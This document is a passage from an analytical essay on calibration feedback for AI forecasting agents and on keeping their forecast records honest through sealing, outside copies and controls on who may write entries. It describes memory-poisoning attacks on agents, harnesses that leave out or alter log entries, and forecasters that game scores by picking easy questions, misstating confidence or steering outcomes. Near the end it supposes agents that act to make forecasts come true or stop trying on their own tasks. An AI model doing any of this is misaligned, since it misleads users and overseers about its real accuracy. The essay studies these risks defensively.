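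The developers deserve credit for publishing the failures, but this is their own account, and the comparison has no control group. The agents write their own questions, so an agent's scores can improve because its questions became easier or its field became calmer. They also look up the outcomes of their own predictions, so the system is not a checked record in the full sense. Each agent makes 10 to 25 predictions every four hours, and many of these must concern the same events. A confidence interval that treated them as independent would be too narrow.

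The surprise rate is a poor measure if it uses the same threshold of 0.40. An agent that gives 55% to events that happen 55% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it misses by 0.45 or 0.55, so it counts as "surprised" every time. If it said 65%, it would count as surprised only for the 45% of events that did not happen, even though its forecasts would be worse. An agent that follows advice to be more confident can therefore cut its surprise rate without learning anything.

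Vyborov's main finding is that between 93.5% and 99.7% of the agents' error is "noise", defined as the same judge giving different answers to equivalent problems. The rest is bias. Vyborov therefore argues that recalibration targets the wrong kind of error.

The figures almost certainly don't measure inconsistency alone, because a Brier score also includes the randomness of the outcome. An agent that always gives 60% to events that happen 60% of the time has no bias and no inconsistency, but its Brier score will be 0.24. If noise means whatever is left after subtracting the bias, 100% of this agent's error counts as noise.

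The published numbers fit that reading. Squaring the 11-point bias gives 0.0121, which is 6.2% of the system's overall Brier score of 0.194 and close to the maximum of 6.5% that Vyborov gives for bias. He cites outside research in which a model answered below 20% in one run and above 80% in another, so inconsistency is a real problem. But its share of the error in this system is unknown, because Vyborov describes no test in which one of these agents answered the same question several times.

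Measuring bias as a share of the total Brier score understates its importance, because most of that score is beyond any forecaster's control. A forecaster who knew only how often events happen in each field would have scored 0.217 on the same questions. The agents beat that by 0.023, and an 11-point bias worsens a score by about half that amount. The biotechnology agent, the best example of successful feedback, improved by correcting this kind of bias.

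### What decides whether a model uses feedback

The effect depends partly on the model. Barkan and colleagues gave nearly all their models identical contracts and the same prompt, and only some changed their decisions. General ability doesn't reliably predict which models will. Claude Opus 4 learned less than every Claude Sonnet model in that experiment, although Xiao and colleagues found that marked examples helped a larger Qwen model and not a smaller one. Developers probably have to test each model.

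Clear advice is not enough either, as the markets and semiconductor agents show. One possible reason is that advice based on an agent's average error can be wrong for a particular question. For example, an agent that is underconfident about share prices and overconfident about mergers might be underconfident overall. It would then be advised to be bolder, and it should ignore that advice when forecasting a merger. Vyborov makes a similar point about global advice, and ForecastCompass avoids some of the problem by keeping a memory for each subject.

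The model also has to weigh feedback against everything else in its context. Live-Evo's prompt tells the model to favor fresh evidence over the advice when they conflict, which is reasonable, but a persuasive article can then outweigh many past failures. This may be why it helps to give the model its lessons before it starts searching. ForecastCompass first shows the model the list of factors from memory while asking which factors it should investigate, and only later shows it the advice on probabilities. On FutureX, removing either part of the memory reduced GPT-5-mini's improvement of 0.054 by about 0.02, so the advice on what to look for was about as useful as the advice on confidence.

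A better experiment would vary whether the record is true. One group of models would read their real history, a second would read the same forecasts with the outcomes shuffled, and a third would be told only that models are usually overconfident. If all three improved equally, the record would be unnecessary. If the first group did best, and models with a history of underconfidence raised their forecasts, that would be good evidence that they learned from the results. Fang and colleagues' five-question games suggest that much of the effect might remain even if the record were false.

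A developer who combines feedback with an outside correction risks correcting the same error twice. Suppose a model's 70% forecasts come true 58% of the time, so a program subtracts 12 points from them. If the model is then given its record and lowers those forecasts to 58% itself, the program will show the user 46%. The developer has to fit the correction to forecasts the model made with the record in its context, and refit it whenever the form of the feedback changes.

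## Keeping a stored record honest and relevant

A developer who uses a model's past results to correct its forecasts, or shows those results to the model, needs an accurate record. A false record can be worse than none, because corrections based on it will make good forecasts worse. It is easy to store the entries, but harder to make sure that nobody has changed them, that none are missing, and that they still describe the model now in use.

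### Who writes the record

The simplest kind of memory lets the model keep its own notes. Suppose the model reads in April that the housing bill failed. When tidying its notes, it might change its 70% forecast that the bill would pass to "leaning yes, with doubts", or delete the entry as out of date. This could happen without any intent to deceive, since a program that keeps only what seems useful could easily do the same. If the model mostly deletes forecasts that turned out wrong, the record will hide its overconfidence, as a log does when users report successes more often than failures.

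The obvious safeguard is to let the model read the record but not write to it. The harness saves each forecast as soon as the model gives it, and any lessons the model writes go into a separate store. But then everyone has to trust the harness and the company that runs it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for building AI agents. In all of them, only the harness wrote the record, and an outsider could not check the record without trusting the harness.

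A harness can leave events out of its record even when nobody means to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5 as the model, these rejections left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs.

Reading the record carefully is a poor defence against tampering. Dai and colleagues made small, careful alterations to 115 records and asked models whether each record had been altered. One model caught 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the untouched records. Another caught 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the untouched records.

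### Sealing a forecast

Cryptography can show that an entry has not changed since a certain time. It does this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. Changing one character of the text gives a very different fingerprint, and no practical way is known to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

Here is how it would work for entry 0412, the 70% forecast on the housing bill:

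1. The software writes the entry in a fixed format and adds a long random number, called a salt.
2. It adds the fingerprint of entry 0411.
3. It computes the fingerprint of the whole text and copies it into entry 0413 when that entry is written.
4. Every hour, it sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party, which notes the time.

If someone changes the 70% to 45% in March, the fingerprint of entry 0412 will no longer match the copy in entry 0413. A determined operator could recompute every fingerprint from 0412 onwards, but the last one would differ from the one the outside party holds. *aiAuthZ* (2026) notes that only an outside copy can expose a complete rewrite of its own log.

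The salt keeps the forecast secret until the operator reveals it. Without a salt, anyone who knew the question could compute the fingerprints of all 101 whole-number percentages and see which one matched. With a salt, the operator can publish the fingerprint in January without revealing the entry until April. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses this method for a forecasting contest. Each agent publishes the fingerprint of its forecasts before a deadline and reveals the forecasts and the salt afterwards, so no agent can copy a rival's forecasts or change its own after the deadline.

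*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system that groups entries into batches and stores one fingerprint per batch on a public blockchain. The software combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and repeats this until one is left. Proving that an entry belongs to a batch of 1,024 takes only ten other fingerprints, and the rest of the batch can stay private. The system added only about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, and the blockchain fees came to just $2.30 for 100,000 entries. A timestamping service would also work if everyone who might dispute the record trusts it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log kept on the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator.

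If the outside party notes the time once an hour, a seal made at 12:05 proves only that the forecast existed by 13:00. That doesn't matter for a bill with eleven weeks to run, but it could matter a great deal for a football match. A seal also can't show that the model produced the number, or that the entry was accurate when the software wrote it. Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records, leaving out a reply in 14 runs and adding an invented sentence in another 14. The harness sealed its records with a chain of fingerprints, and the chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

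### Forecasts that never reach the log

Sealing a log cannot reveal a forecast that nobody entered. Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that applies to forecasts as follows. Suppose a model makes 100 forecasts and the operator logs them all, or suppose it makes 120 and the operator leaves out 20 bad ones. The two logs can be identical, with every fingerprint in order, so nobody can tell from the log alone which happened. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their system.

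Sealing can help someone cheat. An operator could seal two forecasts for each bill, one at 10% and one at 90%, and later reveal only the better one. Counting the unopened seals would expose this. *Foresight Arena* lets anyone register an agent, so a developer could also enter fifty and advertise only the best one. Counting seals would not expose that if the agents appear unrelated.

The most direct safeguard is a second record kept by another organisation. All of the model's replies could pass through a gateway which that organisation runs, and it would store its own copy. Comparing the two records shows what the operator left out and what it made up. Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison with a log of the traffic between harness and model, using rules they had fixed before the records existed. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered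 records. The drawback is that keeping a second copy of every conversation adds privacy risk.

An easier method is to fix the list of questions in advance. If an outsider chooses 500 questions and the model must answer all of them, anyone can see whether an answer is missing. This works for tournaments but not for the questions that users ask.

Zhao and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what a claim means before looking at any records. "Our model's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time" is too vague to check. A checkable version would be "Version 2.3 gave 412 forecasts between 75% and 85% in the first quarter of 2026, on questions due by 30 June, and 78% to 82% of the events happened." It would also specify who recorded the forecasts, who decided the outcomes, and how to treat void questions. A single forecast that appears in the gateway's copy but not in the log would disprove the count,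 but confirming it would require evidence that every forecast went through the gateway.

### Entries planted by outsiders

An assistant that reads web pages, emails and documents may save something from them to its memory, so whoever wrote them can plant a false memory that affects later conversations. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents with false memories and no defences. Between 55% and 67% of their responses moved towards the answer the attacker wanted, although the same agents got 91% to 97% of tasks right without the false memories.

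Deployed assistants have the same weakness. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), researchers planted memories through the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT and Claude in 24 of 25 attempts on each. They used attacks that had already worked in earlier tests, so this rate doesn't show how often attacks succeed in general. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cautions that the success rates above 95% in an earlier report came largely from idealized settings.

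A few false entries can badly distort a forecasting record. If 80 of 100 forecasts made at 80% probability came true and someone adds 20 false failures, the record will show 80 successes in 120 forecasts. A correction fitted to that record will lower every 80% forecast to 67%. Sealing the log doesn't help, because it preserves the false entries along with the true ones.

The best protection against false entries is to control who can write each part of the record. Only the harness should add forecasts, and only the resolver should add outcomes, using the source named in the entry. Nothing the model reads in a chat or on a web page should count as an outcome. When someone finds a false entry, the software can add an entry that cancels it and recompute the totals. These rules exclude outcomes that only the user knows, such as whether she got a job, but the software could keep a separate tally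 of those.

Written lessons are harder to protect than counts because a lesson can contain almost anything. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that saving and retrieving memories freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities, and that existing defences cover only part of the problem.

### When a new version is a new forecaster

Even a true and complete record may describe a forecaster that no longer exists. The weights, prompt, tools and harness can all affect a forecast, so the log should use a new identifier whenever any of them changes. The developer then has to decide which versions to count together. If every change started a new record, a team that edited its prompt every two weeks might never collect the 137 forecasts near 80% needed to detect ordinary overconfidence. Counting all versions together could let a discarded model's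 results keep distorting the corrections for years.

Developers can learn a good deal without waiting for outcomes, by giving both versions the same open questions. Suppose that on some question the old version's answers average μ₁ with variance σ₁², and the new version's average μ₂ with variance σ₂². The expected squared difference between one answer from each is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + σ₁² + σ₂²

The squared difference between two answers from the old version averages 2σ₁². If both versions vary equally from run to run, subtracting this from the average squared difference between old and new answers leaves (μ₁ − μ₂)², the square of the real change. For example, if the squared difference averages 0.0100 between two runs of the old version and 0.0125 between the old version and the new one, the real change is √0.0025, or about 5 percentage points on a typical question.

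A change of 5 points is enough to treat the new version as a new forecaster, since it is as large as many of the calibration errors the record is meant to detect. If the change is only 1 point, combining the versions' records would do little harm. The developer should also check each subject separately, because a new search tool might greatly change forecasts about last week's news without affecting the others. This comparison can show whether the forecasts have changed, but the developer still needs outcomes to tell whether they have improved.

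Updating a data source can also change a program's output. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) describes a program that picks out medical research topics likely to grow quickly. When Gracia reran it on an updated copy of the PubMed database, it chose the same twenty topics but ranked eight of them differently.

Developers should keep results from old versions even after they stop using them for corrections. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoArena* that a memory holding only the latest state is no help if someone returns to an earlier version. They kept a permanent history of changes instead, which improved agents' performance by only 1.5% on average, on tasks other than forecasting.

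### A forecast that outlives its model

A record of long-range forecasts has to deal with the problem of identity, because a model may be retired before its forecasts can be scored. Suppose that in January 2026 a user asks whether a state will approve at least 150,000 new homes by the end of 2028, and Example Model 3 answers 70%. In June 2027 the company replaces it with Example Model 4. In March 2029 the state publishes the final count, 128,000. By then Example Model 3 has been out of service for almost two years, and its forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.49.

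Some of the entry is still useful to whichever model is then in service:

| Part of the old entry | What it can tell a later model |
|---|---|
| Question and outcome | How often states reach targets like this, whoever made the forecast |
| Saved evidence | Which early signs were misleading; not a fair test if the later model's training data includes the result |
| Model 3's reasoning | A possible lesson, such as "don't take the governor's target at face value", to test on the later model's own forecasts |
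| The 70% and its score | Very little about the later model's calibration |

On the day the company retires Model 3, it should put every open question to both Model 3 and Model 4. If Model 3 gives the housing target 55% and Model 4 gives it 40%, the penalties in 2029 will be 0.30 and 0.16, for forecasts made on the same day with the same news available. Hundreds of such pairs would show which model was better at long forecasts. Model 4 would also start its service with a set of long forecasts already on record. Because this is the last chance to query Model 3, the company should run it several times on each question to measure how much its answers vary.

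These measures don't keep a record of three-year forecasts current. If the company replaces its model every eighteen months, no model will be in service when its three-year forecasts resolve. Yearly milestones, such as 50,000 approvals by the end of 2026, would give earlier results, but a model that is well calibrated one year ahead may not be well calibrated three years ahead. For long forecasts, people may have to judge the company's methods over several generations of models.

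Gracia, for example, has sealed six lists of topics and must wait until early 2029 for five of them to be judged, and until early 2030 for the last. Only the two most recent lists come from the exact version of the program that Gracia tested on past data. Success for the other four would be evidence about closely related versions.

The data used to settle a question can also change before the question resolves. Updates to PubMed replaced 1.3 million of the 40 million records in Gracia's starting copy. Whoever writes a three-year question should therefore state which version of the data will settle it.

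### One user's history and everyone else's

A record limited to one user would grow too slowly. At ten forecasts a month, it would take more than eleven years to collect enough forecasts to detect ordinary overconfidence. One user's questions would also be unrepresentative. A housing lobbyist asks mainly about housing bills, perhaps mainly the ones in trouble, so a record of her forecasts may not be useful even for another lobbyist.

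Pooling thousands of users' forecasts solves the shortage but creates a privacy problem, because the question itself can be private. "Will my divorce be final by June?" or "Will our merger with a rival go through?" could identify someone even without a name. Pooling only the counts would help, because the shared record then shows that a 70% forecast failed but not what it was about. But a person still has to tell the software what happened or let it search for the answer. Small groups are also risky, because if only one user asked about mergers this month, the merger count describes that user's question.

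Adding random noise to the counts, as in differential privacy, can hide any one person's contribution. Noise of about 14 forecasts either way would change the success rate by 1.4 percentage points in a group of 1,000 forecasts, but by 70 points in a group of 20. The method therefore has little effect on corrections based on many forecasts, but makes corrections for rare subjects impossible.

Users may also want to delete their data, while a sealed log is supposed to keep everything. *aiAuthZ* computes its fingerprints from a digest of the content, not from the stored text, so the software can erase the text without breaking the chain. A forecasting log could similarly erase the question but keep the probability and outcome. Deleting these too could bias the record, because if people were more likely to delete conversations in which the assistant had been wrong, the remaining forecasts would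 make the model look more accurate than it was. Even with the outcome kept, nobody could recheck it once the question was erased.

### What current assistants remember

The memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini helps the assistants fit their answers to the user, partly because it is selective and easy to change. Those properties also make it unsuitable as a checked record.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant doesn't retain every detail, and what it draws from past chats can change as it updates what seems most useful to remember. Users can correct or delete memories, and temporary chats create none. Some plans offer a version history for saved memories, which is a step towards a fixed record. The assistant may also list the sources behind a personalized answer, though not necessarily all of them. OpenAI doesn't describe any step that resolves or scores old forecasts,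 or any label showing which model made them. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* relays OpenAI's own measurement that factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. A forecasting record that lost one entry in six would be poor, especially if the losses weren't random.

Claude can search a user's earlier conversations and keep a memory, as Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. For the housing bill, search is more useful because it could find the January chat containing the original 70%. Users can edit the memory, and Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* reports that they can also reset it permanently. Some topics never enter it, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* lists criminal history and immigration status among them. Leaving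 these out is sensible for privacy, but the record would then lack forecasts about visa applications. A record meant to last three years would also have to survive changes to the memory system. Anthropic has already moved users to a new one and gave them until 9 September 2026 to export what the old one held.

Gemini users can add, edit and delete saved information, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Google's *Personal Intelligence* says only that Gemini "will try to" explain which personal information it used. That is too weak a guarantee for someone who needs to know whether Gemini used the record to make a forecast.

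A user could ask any of these assistants to remember a forecast and its deadline, and later enter the result. But this would be a private record that she could edit, with no outside timestamp and too few entries to measure calibration.

Developers have better tools for this. With Anthropic's memory tool for developers, Claude sends a request to read or write a file, and the developer's software carries it out. That software could block changes to old entries, seal new ones and accept outcomes only from a resolver. The developer would have to build these safeguards, but nothing about the model prevents it.

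### Choosing easy questions

Rewarding a forecaster for a good record also rewards changes that improve the record without improving the forecasts. This applies to a language model if developers train it on its scores or keep whichever version scores best.

Judging forecasts by calibration alone encourages forecasters to misstate their confidence. *Calibration tools & perverse incentives*, a post on the blog Minding Our Way, describes its writer's temptation to record near-certain predictions at 80% to repair a bad-looking graph. Suppose only 10 of 20 forecasts at 80% have come true. Recording another 20 events at 80% when they are really 95% likely would bring the total to about 29 out of 40, or 72%, and hide most of the overconfidence. The Brier score discourages this, because calling a 95% event 80% adds 0.0225 to the expected penalty.

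A forecaster that can decline questions can still improve its average Brier score by answering only the easy ones, because near-certain events carry much smaller expected penalties than uncertain ones. An assistant might do this by giving percentages when the answer is obvious and vague words when it isn't.

Giving every forecaster the same questions removes the choice of questions. Where that isn't possible, the record should count refusals and compare each forecast with a baseline. *Foresight Arena* subtracts the agent's Brier score from that of the market price, so an agent that copies the market gets zero, however easy the questions are. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting a true advantage of 0.02 in Brier score takes about 350 forecasts if the agent typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points.

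The baseline for a forecaster's record has to come from the questions the forecaster could have chosen. In a test on past data, Gracia's program picked research topics 120 times, and 85 of the picks went on to at least triple their yearly publications and reach 100 a year. The program chose from a shortlist of promising candidates, and random picks from that shortlist would have produced 26.7 such successes, so the program did about three times better than chance. Random picks from all the topics in the database would have produced only 1.8, and using that baseline would make the program look 47 times better than chance.

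### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecaster can also improve its score by making events more predictable. Proper scoring rules don't prevent this, because the proof that they reward honesty assumes that the forecast has no effect on the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

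Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examine what happens without it. Let f(p) be the chance of the event after the forecaster publishes the forecast p. The expected Brier penalty is then

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The last term would be constant if the forecast had no influence on the event, but here it also depends on the forecast. It is smallest when the event is nearly certain or nearly impossible, so the forecaster gains by pushing the event towards either extreme.

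Their example is a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. In the example,

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three forecasts make themselves true: 10%, 60% and 90%. Putting these and two others into the formula for the penalty gives:

| Published forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Expected Brier penalty |
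|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecaster gets the best score by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast is inaccurate, and it makes a run more than nine times as likely as the honest forecast of 10% would.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not only the Brier score, there are situations where the only accurate forecast doesn't get the best expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. Their numerical results come from simple simulations, so the size of the problem in practice is unknown. A forecast about the weather has no influence on the weather, and a forecast given privately to one user about a housing bill has hardly any on the bill,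 but a widely read forecast about a bank, a share price or an election can influence the outcome.

A checked record might not show that the AI's published forecasts influenced the outcomes. If the AI published a 90% chance of a run for each of a hundred banks and ninety had runs, its calibration would look perfect, even if the forecasts had caused some of those runs. To detect the influence, someone would have to compare those banks with similar ones whose forecasts stayed secret.

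One reply is to design a better scoring rule. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some rules keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired, provided there is a limit to how strongly forecasts affect events. But these rules penalize mistakes very unevenly. Suppose each point added to the forecast can move the true chance by up to one point. To keep the error within one percentage point, their rule penalizes a small mistake near 67% about 4,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. A model trained on such a rule might learn very little about forecasts near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can keep the error as small as desired. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes another family of rules for yes-or-no questions, in a model that also includes audits.

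Another reply is to change how the forecaster learns, since the trouble arises when it is rewarded for moving the outcome. If training instead treats the chance of a run as given and moves the next forecast towards it, the forecaster isn't rewarded for causing one. In the bank example, when the forecast starts at 50%, the true chance is 47.6%, so the forecast moves there and gradually settles at 10%. When it starts at 70%, the true chance is 71.8%, and the forecast climbs to 90%. Both forecasts end up accurate, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to fail. Training on past events also doesn't reward influence, because new forecasts can't change them.

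The developer could also score only forecasts that nobody acted on. Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier proposals to have an AI predict situations it can't influence. An assistant's developer could approximate this by sealing its forecasts on a random set of questions until the outcomes are known. Users who asked those questions would get no forecast, so the method suits test questions better than real requests.

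These replies mostly concern forecasts that influence events by being published. An agent with access to email or a company's software could also act to make its forecast come true, and a coding agent that gives itself a 5% chance of finishing a task could stop trying. Scoring an agent on forecasts about its own work is therefore risky unless somebody also checks the work. For other events, the developer can use a forecasting model that has no power to act on them.
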